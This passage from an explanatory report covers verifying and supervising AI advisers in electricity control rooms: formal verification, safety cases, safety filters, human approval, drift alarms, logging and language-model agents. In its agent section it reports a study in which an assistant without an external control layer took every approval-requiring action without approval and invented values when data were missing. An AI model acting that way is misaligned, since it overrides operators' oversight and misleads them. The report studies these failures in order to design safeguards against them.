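A cheaper remedy is to put a straight line above each ReLU. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

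y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which gives the exact answer without any splitting. In larger networks, the lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value. Programs such as α,β-CROWN therefore start with lines and split the problem where the gap is too wide.

Random tests can easily miss the worst case even in this small network. Only one random input in 10,000 makes y exceed 0.99, so 1,000 random tests would probably not include such an input.

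### What researchers have proved about grids

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first method of this kind for power systems. Their neural networks classified a grid's condition as safe or unsafe. In some tests, "safe" meant that the grid could lose any one component without breaking a limit, and in others it meant that small oscillations would die out.

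Researchers represented each ReLU in a neural network by a yes-or-no variable and used an optimisation program to search near a known grid condition for one that the network classified differently. If none existed, they had proved that the classification stayed the same throughout that neighbourhood. A small rise in demand can make a safe grid unsafe, so they also had to calculate whether the grid was actually safe to tell whether a changed classification was a mistake. They demonstrated the method on grids with 9, 14 and 162 connection points. On the smallest grid, retraining the network with the mistakes they had found made it more accurate and harder to mislead.

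Verification programs can now handle larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen et al., 2025) reports on a contest that included 69 problems from optimal power flow. The networks had between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and between 22 and 402 inputs. The programs had to determine whether, for demands close to a known case, a network's answer could break a limit on power balance, line loading, generator output or voltage by more than a stated tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved that the limit would hold in 58 problems and found inputs that broke it in another 5, settling 91 per cent of the problems. The other programs settled between 25 and 83 per cent.

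Verification programs can themselves be wrong. In the contest's main track, one program that relies on sampling gave 55 answers that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, and two others gave 5 and 2. The organisers found that rounding could make the same input break a limit on one computer but not on another, so they then allowed a tolerance of one part in a million when checking counterexamples. This raised the counts to 437, 17 and 20. α,β-CROWN had no such errors under either rule. An operator that receives a proof from a vendor should ask which program produced it and repeat it with a second one. It should also use a limit slightly stricter than the real one to allow for rounding.

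Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of demand in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks to predict the voltages that let a grid run at the lowest cost within its operating limits. Ordinary training penalises only the violations that occur in the training examples. Their method also penalises the worst violation that straight-line bounds cannot rule out. After training, they used α,β-CROWN to calculate an upper bound on violations that holds for every combination of demands between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. The table shows how far a voltage could go beyond its limit, as a percentage of nominal voltage.

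| Connection points | Neurons in each of three layers | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, new training | Worst in 5,000 tests, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 344% | 13% | 0% |
| 118 | 100 | 132% | 38% | 2% |
| 300 | 150 | 273% | 37% | 8% |
| 793 | 250 | 5,300% | 35% | 5% |

The improvement is large, but a ceiling of 35 per cent at a 230 kV substation still allows a voltage about 80 kV beyond the limit, which no control room could rely on. Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure might have to fall further before wide use. When they say they verified all operating limits, they mean that they calculated a ceiling on how far each one could be exceeded, and most of those ceilings are above zero. They did prove that the network for the 57-point grid never overloads a line within the stated range of demand.

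The true worst case lies between the last two columns. The researchers stopped each search after a few minutes, and some of the ceiling comes from loose bounds rather than real violations. The networks took only demand as input, so the results apply to one fixed grid layout and not to a grid that has just lost a line. On the largest grid, the power that the predicted voltages implied for each customer differed from that customer's actual demand by about 15 per cent on average.

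The same team tested a second design, which predicts only generator settings and uses a conventional program to calculate the resulting voltages. This keeps supply and demand in balance, but the verification method cannot analyze that program's calculation. Like this design, the voltage adviser recommends settings, so with these methods the operator might prove that the settings stay within the equipment's limits, but not that the resulting voltages stay within the band at every substation.

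A proof about one recommendation also does not show that a series of them keeps the grid steady. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use the program to check behaviour over time, such as which conditions a controlled system can reach and whether it settles after a disturbance. In the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN solved every problem in two sets of this kind. The networks in those sets had at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs, whereas the adviser depends on 6,000 readings.

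### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It should start with a claim specific enough for somebody to disprove. For the adviser, the claim might be that using it within its permitted limits leads to no more than 0.25 uncorrected voltage excursions a year. The operator then has to support several smaller claims:

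- The adviser seldom gives dangerous advice. The evidence comes from past data, simulated faults and shadow operation.
- If it does, another program, a person or the substation controllers usually prevent the harm. The evidence comes from tests with real hardware.
- The readings are genuine and recent. The evidence comes from tests of authentication and of the data link.
- The version in service is the version that staff tested. A short code calculated from the model's file can confirm this.

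The way the argument combines these claims matters as much as the evidence for each. Suppose the adviser gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 times, or 10.5 times a year. A separate program checks the resulting voltages and misses 1 dangerous recommendation in 50, and the substation controllers fail to correct 1 in 5 of those it misses. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the expected number of uncorrected excursions is

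10.5 × 1/50 × 1/5 ≈ 0.04 a year

That is well within the limit. But the checking program uses the same state estimate as the adviser. If a false estimate causes half of the dangerous recommendations and the program misses all of those, the figure becomes

(5.25 + 5.25 × 1/50) × 1/5 ≈ 1.07 a year

This is more than four times the limit, although every test result is the same. PSRC likewise warns that software failures are not independent and that a second copy of the same software does not improve reliability. The safety case therefore has to show where each check gets its data.

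Safety cases have a poor reputation among some engineers because the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The operator can reduce this bias by having one engineer argue against the adviser and including the objections in the safety case. It must also review the case whenever the vendor retrains the model or the grid changes.

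### Showing an assessor a secret model

An outside assessor has less reason to approve the adviser but needs access to things that their owners want to protect. The vendor does not want to reveal the model, and the operator does not want to release its network model. The assessor has a secret too, since a vendor that knew the test scenarios could train on them. They could protect all three by testing on the operator's premises:

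1. The vendor installs the model on a guarded server with no outside connection. Everyone records the code calculated from its file.
2. The assessor brings scenarios that the vendor and operator have not seen.
3. The server runs the scenarios using the real network model.
4. The operator's staff review the results before they leave the building. They may hide the names of substations but may not remove failures.
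5. The assessor's report includes the code, so that a regulator can later check which version passed.

The assessor can find failures just by running the model. Formal verification requires access to the model's parameters, so the verification program has to run on the guarded server as well.

The assessor also needs a record of every earlier attempt. An adviser that fails once in 10,000 times has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 independent tests without a failure. A vendor that could repeat the full set of tests ten times in private, with new scenarios each time, would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one run without failures to present.

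Controlled remote access is cheaper and suits repeat tests after an update. The assessor sends scenarios over a secure connection and receives the recommendations, but not the model or the grid data. The operator should limit and log these requests, because someone with enough answers could work out how the grid responds, as they could from the adviser's log.

Sometimes secrecy will still prevent a check. For example, if the vendor refuses to disclose its training data, the assessor cannot rule out that the vendor trained the model on some of the storms in the test. The safety case should then list as unproven the claim that the training data excluded those storms, and give the test result less weight.

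### What standards and laws require

CISA and its partners warn that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology (OT). They list three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but all three are about security.

The main international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, has four levels of reliability. A function needed no more than once a year must fail less than 1 time in 10 to meet the lowest level, and less than 1 time in 100 to meet the next. Proving even the lowest level by experience alone would take about 30 years without a failure. The standard therefore also sets rules for how engineers design, review and test the software. Those rules are hard to apply to a neural network, because no particular line of code carries out a particular requirement. The 2010 edition advises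 against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

In 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies an AI system by its role and by how far existing safety methods can assess it. An AI may make decisions within a safety function, affect that function only indirectly, or be separate enough to have no effect. The voltage adviser probably belongs in the second group as long as the substation controllers provide the protection. It could move into the first if it began to control voltage on its own. The report's guidance is not binding. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In the meantime, the operator's safest course is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment that engineers can assess under IEC 61508.

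Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on 7 April that NIST was starting work on a profile, a guide to applying its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in critical infrastructure. The profile will cover rigorous testing and verification, predictable behaviour, explanations, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and safe ways to fail. One example in the note is a monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. The profile should also help operators state their requirements to suppliers. The note sets no failure rate or length of trial. On its *Concept Note* web page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, and the operator could join to ask for guidance on how to count rare emergencies.

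The EU AI Act goes further because it is law. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The invented operator's grid is in North America, but its vendor would have to consider the Act before selling the adviser in Europe. Whether the adviser is a safety component is debatable. The vendor could argue that the adviser only recommends settings and that other equipment protects the grid. A regulator could reply that bad advice might still endanger people, and that the vendor promises fewer voltage excursions.

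The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must test their systems against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand, but the Act lets them choose the thresholds.

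Providers of AI for infrastructure can generally carry out the required assessment themselves, so the Act does not guarantee that an outside assessor will examine the model. Authorities can demand documentation and the data used for training and testing, including by remote access where appropriate. They can also obtain source code, under stricter conditions. They must protect any confidential information they receive.

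An amending law postponed the start of these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A European operator that buys an AI adviser before then may therefore get little help from the Act, so it should write the test stages, the failure threshold and the assessor's access into the purchase contract.

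## Limiting and supervising an AI system in operation

An AI adviser that has passed every test can still give bad advice in conditions the tests did not cover. The operator therefore needs checks that work even when the AI is wrong. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), describes the goal as a grid that can keep operating safely if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it.

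### Six layers

For the voltage adviser, the layers come in this order:

1. Input checks reject readings that are missing, too old or physically impossible, such as 2,300 kV at a 230 kV substation.
2. The AI recommends settings, using only the readings that passed.
3. A safety filter, which is a separate program, blocks or corrects any recommendation that would break an operating limit.
4. The person on shift approves or rejects the result, if there is time.
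5. A fallback controller takes over when the AI is unavailable or staff no longer trust it. Here it is the existing automation in the substations.
6. Protection relays disconnect equipment before it suffers damage. The AI has no connection through which it could change their settings.

The layers provide less protection than they appear to if they share data, as the adviser and the checking program did in the safety case. The substation controllers and relays therefore need their own instruments.

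Relays cannot replace the layers above them, because they protect equipment rather than the supply of electricity. In the Iberian blackout, disconnections by protective devices drove the voltage higher.

### How a safety filter works

Engineers often write a voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. Suppose a substation is at 1.03 (about 237 kV) and its upper limit is 1.05 (241.5 kV). The adviser proposes raising a nearby generator's voltage target by 0.04. According to the filter's network model, each unit of change in the target moves the substation's voltage by 0.8 units, so the result would be

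1.03 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 1.062

This is above the limit. The largest increase that stays within it is

(1.05 − 1.03) / 0.8 = 0.025

The filter therefore cuts the change from +0.04 to +0.025. If its prediction may be wrong by 0.005, it has to keep that much in reserve:

(1.05 − 1.03 − 0.005) / 0.8 ≈ 0.019

A real filter has to check all the settings together. Two generators might each propose +0.02, and either change alone would bring the voltage to a harmless 1.046. If both have the same effect on the substation, the two together would bring it to 1.062. The filter can look for the set of changes u that is closest to the AI's proposal u_AI and keeps every substation within its limits:

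minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to v_min + m ≤ v + Su ≤ v_max − m

v is the list of present voltages, S is a table of how much each setting changes each voltage, and m is the allowance for error.

Some filters also restrict how quickly a system may approach a limit, using a control barrier function, h, that measures the remaining margin. In the example, h = 1.05 − 1.03 = 0.02. If each step may use at most half the margin, the voltage may rise to at most 1.04 and the setting by at most 0.0125 (ignoring prediction error), which leaves a margin of at least 0.01 for the next decision.

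Filters can also block useful actions. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports that grid operators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are considering such methods for connecting renewable generators and other small sources. It warns that nobody yet understands well how much a filter might limit those devices' ability to help the grid, for example by supporting its frequency after a disturbance.

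### What poor data do to the permitted range

The filter has to allow for the worst voltage that its data leave possible. The table continues the example, with the allowance of 0.005 for prediction error included throughout. (The other figures are invented.)

| Data the filter receives | What it has to assume | Largest permitted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and fresh | Nothing further | 0.019 |
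| Two minutes old | Voltage may have risen by 0.004 since | 0.014 |
| No word on whether a neighbour's line is in service | Each unit of change may move the voltage by 1.0 instead of 0.8 | 0.015 |
| Local reading missing, estimated from other substations | Estimate may be 0.010 too low | 0.006 |
| Laplace noise of scale 0.002 added for privacy | Reading may be 0.0124 too low, which covers all but one case in 1,000 | 0.003 |

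With a noise scale of 0.003, the allowance for noise is about 0.019. Adding the 0.005 for prediction error brings the total to about 0.024, more than the remaining margin of 0.02. The filter would then order a lower voltage at a substation where the voltage is probably within its limits. If the total allowance exceeds 0.05, half the width of the permitted band, no setting can satisfy both the upper and the lower limit, and the operator has to use the fallback controller.

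The filter can run on the operator's guarded server with the full network model and live readings, while the vendor's AI works from a reduced set of data. The AI will then make some poor proposals, which the filter corrects, so keeping data from the AI reduces efficiency somewhat but affects safety much less. This is better than reducing the allowance, which would let the AI save more energy but only hide the risk.

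### Evidence from cooling systems

The best-documented cases of machine learning controlling real facilities involve cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. Staff told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the software could make the changes itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

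The system that followed controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it sent readings from thousands of sensors to an AI in the cloud. The AI predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and chose the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Staff could also switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules then took over without a sudden jump in settings.

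Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. The company had kept the AI within a narrow range of actions and accepted smaller savings in return. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent for the earlier advisory system, but the higher figure does not show that human approval saves more energy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

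DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane later tried a similar method in two commercial buildings. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the best score. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-month trial in each building, with the AI and Trane's rule-based controller running the cooling on alternate days. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

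Their filter shows one way to set the allowance for error. Several neural networks predicted the result of each action, and the filter kept the action only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree and α sets the degree of caution. In the voltage example, an average of 1.046 with a disagreement of 0.003 and α = 2 gives 1.052, so the filter would reject the action. The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely when they have learned from the same records.

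The trials also revealed problems that matter for the voltage adviser. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured conditions, and sometimes no action satisfied all the limits on actions. Both the AI and the rule-based controller occasionally broke limits on measured conditions, in some cases because people had set those limits too tightly. Early models' predictions often failed to account for the AI's actions, because the old controller had nearly always done the same thing and so the records held few examples of anything else. A voltage archive in which staff always connect the same capacitor bank at noon could cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

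*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Other companies have used AI for longer. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has used AI to set airflow since 2021 and has cut fan energy by 20 per cent in one pilot region. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 14 to 21 per cent over 2,000 hours in a working data centre, with no safety violations. Even if every hour counted as an independent test, the 3/n rule would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 13 violations a year.

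All these results come from developers or their partners. They are good evidence that a filter, a local check and a fallback can work together, but they may not apply to a power grid, which can collapse in seconds, while a server room usually takes minutes to overheat.

### Evidence from grids

The closest real case to the voltage adviser is a system that Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan has used since 16 May 2023, described by Fukuzawa (2026) in *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control*. Its developers calculated the best settings for a year of past grid conditions and trained AI models to reproduce them. The models now use live data to recommend settings for transformers, generators and other voltage equipment. Fukuzawa, who works for the company, concludes that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with the AI's help. The case shows that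 such advice can stay in service for years, though the AI advises operators and does not control the grid directly.

There seems to be no public field trial of a learned controller running a live grid behind a safety filter. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes tests with real inverters and batteries, but in a laboratory. Other recent work uses simulation:

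- Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, had a filter simulate each proposed action before allowing it. Learned controllers without the filter coped badly with stress, while methods that considered only safety were too cautious. Malik describes the protection as independent of how well the AI was trained, but it still depends on how well the simulation matches the grid.
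- *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested filters in a detailed simulation of a disturbance. Without them, the frequency at several inverters fell below the limit. With them, the inverters supplied extra power, which also reduced the dip at conventional generators.

Training an AI to respect limits does not make a filter unnecessary. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares ways of controlling batteries, solar panels and flexible demand on a simulated local grid. Under ordinary conditions, all of them kept the voltage within limits nearly all the time. When the researchers tightened the limits, the voltage was outside them for this many steps per run:

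| Method | Steps outside the limits |
|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 |
| AI trained with an explicit constraint on violations | 7.94 |
| Conventional voltage control | 5.97 |
| AI trained without that constraint | 4.91 |

The AI trained specifically to avoid violations did worse than conventional control. The other AI did better than both but still went outside the limits almost five times per run.

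### When human approval works

Human approval is too slow for some events. The person on shift has 90 seconds to read and decide on a recommendation, but the three bursts of disconnections in the Iberian blackout took 20 seconds. CISA and its partners also warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Substation controllers and relays should handle anything that has to happen within seconds.

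With more time, people may stop checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Percentages from students in a laboratory may not apply to control-room staff, but professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a related study.

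The adviser's low error rate and the volume of its recommendations make this worse. Suppose, as in the safety case, that one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter misses one in 50 of those. If the failures are independent, one recommendation in 500,000 is dangerous and still reaches the screen. Someone who works 150 twelve-hour shifts a year sees 21,600 recommendations, and would see a dangerous one about every 23 years. Few people could stay alert for that long, and spending 90 seconds reading each recommendation would take more than three and a half hours of every shift.

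The operator can make approval more meaningful by asking for it less often. If the adviser made a recommendation only when a change would bring a worthwhile benefit, it might make 30 a day (one every 48 minutes) instead of 288. The screen should show the predicted voltages, any correction by the filter and a local reading that bypasses the state estimate.

Staff can also measure whether human approval stops dangerous recommendations. If people typically accept recommendations within three seconds, they are not reading them. During quiet hours, a supervisor could insert an occasional false recommendation that the SCADA system is set not to carry out. If staff catch 12 of 20, the safety case should not assume that they stop 90% of dangerous recommendations, and they may catch fewer during a storm.

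An advisory AI's good record under human approval is weak evidence of how it would perform without approval. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), people corrected a learned controller's actions during training. The paper notes that the training results include those corrections, so they do not by themselves show that the controller is safe alone. An operator that wants its advisory AI to act without approval has to test it again as a closed-loop controller. Removing the approval step after such testing would still be more honest than keeping a button that everyone presses automatically, because the safety case would then rely on a check that no longer exists in practice.

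### When to leave AI control

Engineers use the word drift for a model's loss of accuracy as the grid changes. Comparing predicted with measured voltages reveals it, and a running score catches small errors that persist:

new score = max(0, old score + error − 0.8)

Suppose the error is normally about 0.4 kV, so the score stays near zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds 5. A single error of 3 kV adds 2.2, which disappears within half an hour. If a new transmission line raises the typical error to 1.5 kV, the score grows by 0.7 each time and sets off the alarm after eight recommendations, or 40 minutes. (These figures are invented.)

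The alarm does not show what has changed. Luo and colleagues compared two temperature sensors that should have agreed and found that readings drifted over time, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. The operator can likewise compare two voltage instruments at one substation before it concludes that the model is at fault.

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The operator might choose these.

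| Sign | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Newest reading is over a minute old | Stop advice | Ten minutes of fresh data |
| Three or more lines are out of service | Stop advice | Two or fewer out for an hour |
| Drift score exceeds 5 | Stop advice, call an engineer | Engineer has found and fixed the cause |
| Filter corrects over 5 per cent of a day's recommendations | Review the model next day | Review finds no fault |
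| Model's file does not match the tested version | Stop advice, call the security team | Tested version restored |

Resuming the adviser requires more than the disappearance of the sign that stopped it, so that the adviser does not switch on and off every few minutes.

The handover to fallback settings can itself disturb the voltage. If the adviser has moved a generator's voltage target to 1.04 and the fallback setting is 1.00, an immediate switch would drop the nearby substation's voltage by 0.032, or over 7 kV. Four steps of 0.01 would lower it by less than 2 kV at a time. The filter should also keep some equipment in reserve for the fallback, because an adviser that saves energy by using every capacitor bank leaves none for the substation controllers to connect when the voltage sags.

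### Practising without the AI

Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, say that staff must be able to take manual control when a tool malfunctions. They also point out that staff must stay able to perform some high-impact tasks so rare that a person may never do them in a career. NERC's standard PER-005 requires operators to list the tasks that affect reliability and check that staff can do them. Setting voltages is an everyday task for staff, but an AI adviser makes it a rare one.

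The operator could switch the adviser off for one day in 20 so that staff can still manage without it. If the adviser normally cuts energy losses by 2 per cent, the average saving would fall only to 1.9 per cent. Staff also need to practise handling storms in a simulator, because practice on quiet days is not enough.

Simulator training should include cases where the AI gives wrong advice. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes a study of 24 people running a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Realistic training needs real fault records and parts of the network model, so trainers and night-shift staff need permission to see them.

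### What the log should keep

Investigators need to know what the AI adviser recommended, what data it had and who acted on the recommendation. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. The log should also record the model version, the filter's corrections, how long the operator took to decide and the voltages that followed.

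The reason to keep less than the full log is that it is as sensitive as the network model. Storing all of it costs little, since six thousand readings every five minutes, at eight bytes each, come to about 5 gigabytes a year. The operator can separate the parts of the log by how much they reveal.

| Part of the log | How long to keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, model version, whether staff accepted, reasons for leaving AI control | Life of the adviser plus five years | Control-room staff, engineers, regulator |
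| Recommended settings, predicted and measured voltages, filter's corrections | Two years | Staff on shift for the past day; named engineers and investigators for the rest |
| All readings and the state estimate | 90 days, or until an investigation ends | Investigators, and engineers with a second person's approval |
| Monthly error rates without locations | No limit | Vendor |

If nobody noticed a fault for four months, the full readings from when it began would already be gone. The operator could therefore keep one complete entry a day for two years. This would give engineers 730 entries to compare, while exposing far less data to theft than a full log of 210,000.

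The operator should keep the log on its own server, with a copy at a second site. The adviser and the control room should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if an entry is missing or altered. An intruder who controlled the whole server could recalculate every code, so the operator should also send the latest code, which reveals nothing about the grid, to an outside party such as its auditor each day.

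## Language models and agents in control rooms

The voltage adviser's output is a list of settings, so a safety filter can check each one against a limit. Large language models are harder to check because they write text, and staff can ask them about almost anything. An AI agent built on one can also run other software. Suppose the vendor offers the transmission operator an assistant of this kind for the same control room. (The assistant is invented too.)

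### What staff would use an assistant for

The simplest use of language models is searching documents, as workers at the Diablo Canyon nuclear station do. An operator could ask which procedure applies to an overheating transformer and get the right page instead of a list of files. An assistant could also turn 300 alarms into a short account of which lines are out of service. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) mentions one system, aLLarMa, that interprets alarms using a map of how facts about the equipment are related.

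Drafting a switching plan is riskier, because a wrong step can cut off customers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) deals with cases where utilities switch off lines for public safety, such as to prevent wildfires. Staff must then decide quickly whether switching off more lines would relieve overloads. The researchers trained a language model to imitate the choices of a conventional optimisation program. The model writes its plan in a restricted format that other software can read and check.

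Agents can also run grid studies by choosing a simulation, filling in its inputs and explaining the result. eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is an early project of this kind. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes combining it with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that helps to check the model's outputs. According to Mylonas and colleagues, the published design includes human review but nothing that blocks an action until someone approves it.

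Language models and agents are rarely in live use. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, calls work on agents in power engineering almost entirely experimental. The document search at Diablo Canyon is still the clearest example of live use at a utility. Larson reports that the US Department of Energy's grid awards include EPRI's Scalable Agentic Grid Engine. The award shows that the department wants such a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool works.

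The nuclear industry has tested a language model in a role closer to operation, though only on a testbed. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4o current measurements and a digital twin's predictions. The model quoted the values correctly, flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates, and suggested moving a control rod in steps of 5 per cent with 30-second pauses. The paper concludes that it could help operators without replacing them, but a few good answers are not enough to establish an error rate.

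### How often they make mistakes

Mylonas and colleagues did measure error rates. They connected an assistant to a digital twin of Greece's transmission grid and gave it 118 tasks, five times each. The language model could only choose analysis programs and fill in their inputs. A separate control layer enforced four rules:

- run only programs on an approved list;
- stop after five steps;
- get a person's approval for any action with side effects, such as sending a notification;
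- copy every number in the answer directly from a program's results.

The assistant completed 93.7 per cent of the tasks, and the four rules held in every run. In 11 runs it chose the wrong data or inputs, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand, or the hour before or after the one requested. The numbers in those answers were real, so an operator would have to read the labels to notice the mistake.

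The researchers then tested the same model without the control layer. In all 45 runs that required approval, it carried out the action without approval. The programs' results supported the numbers in only 39 per cent of its answers, and when the requested data were missing, it made values up. The layer had prevented all of these failures while adding 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

These results are good evidence for putting the rules outside the model, but weaker evidence about human approval, because a test program approved the proposals automatically in place of an operator. Nobody knows whether a tired operator would have noticed that three of the proposals covered only one of the two lines requested.

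*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the voltage adviser's. A power-flow study calculates the voltages and flows on a grid, but sometimes it finds no solution, for instance because the grid lacks voltage support. Seven language models had to repair 46 such cases on each of two test grids, and could adjust the same kinds of equipment as the adviser. The table gives the share of cases that four of the models solved on the grid with 89 connection points.

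| Model | Whole plan at once, no feedback | One agent with a simulator | Three cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

Access to a simulator improved results considerably, while extra agents added cost and sometimes made results worse. DeepSeek often failed to return its answer in the required format, though software can detect this error.

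The perfect scores overstate the models' reliability. Each model attempted each case once, and 46 successes out of 46 are compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent on similar cases. The test also counted a case as solved even if some voltages ended up outside their permitted band. The researchers reported these voltage violations separately, but for the adviser's purposes such a case would be a failure. The agents had up to 40 minutes per case, eight times as long as the adviser has.

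Searching records was harder. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about 761 devices, with two years of hourly readings and almost 25,000 documents. A typical question required the model to find an inspection report, work out which measurements it concerned and check how those had changed since. The best model scored 74.2 per cent on a combined measure of retrieval and reasoning. The devices and records were artificial because real ones are confidential, so models might score higher or lower on a utility's own files.

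Trashchenkov tested agents on 41 small engineering problems and had a program recalculate each answer. Three leading agents scored between 0.95 and 1.00 out of 1. Four other widely available models scored between 0.44 and 0.93, depending partly on the software that ran them. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small, which could lead an engineer to choose a circuit breaker that cannot interrupt the actual current. The checking program was also wrong once, when locating a fault. The bug was discovered because all three leading agents gave the same correct location.

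An agent can also reach a correct final answer through poor work. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), agents searched for pairs of equipment failures that would overload a grid. They differed in whether they found the worst pair, whether they repeated checks needlessly, and whether they backed up their reports with evidence. A buyer should therefore ask for the record of each step as well as the score.

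### What counts as a safety decision

CISA and its partners warn that language models can invent plausible but false information, and so "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They still see a role for these models in supporting decisions and automating routine tasks, mostly in business systems.

Those who want wider use point first to the amount of information that control rooms handle. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, and Choi and colleagues write that these process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Many utilities avoid machine learning because it requires specialists, labelled data and computing power. A pre-trained model that they could easily adapt would make AI available to them. Mylonas and colleagues add that getting a result takes five to eight steps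 on a conventional dashboard but only one typed request with an assistant. They have yet to test whether this helps real operators work faster or catch the assistant's mistakes.

Choi and colleagues compare doubts about AI to the public's early distrust of electric light, though they also call for rigorous testing and human oversight. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong answer from a language model can look just like a right one, whereas anyone can see that a light bulb has failed.

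The two sides are closer than this suggests, since neither proposes letting a language model run a grid alone. An assistant can also affect a safety decision without making it, which is a harder problem. For example, if twelve lines are out of service and the assistant's summary lists only eleven, the operator decides what to do next believing that the twelfth line is carrying power.

The hypothetical operator could therefore sort uses by what would happen if an answer were wrong and nobody checked it. Finding a procedure is fairly safe if the assistant opens the original page. A summary of outages needs a separate program that counts the outages in the SCADA system and displays a warning if its count differs from the summary's. A switching plan from the assistant should go through the same study and approval as a junior engineer's.

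### How confidential data can leave

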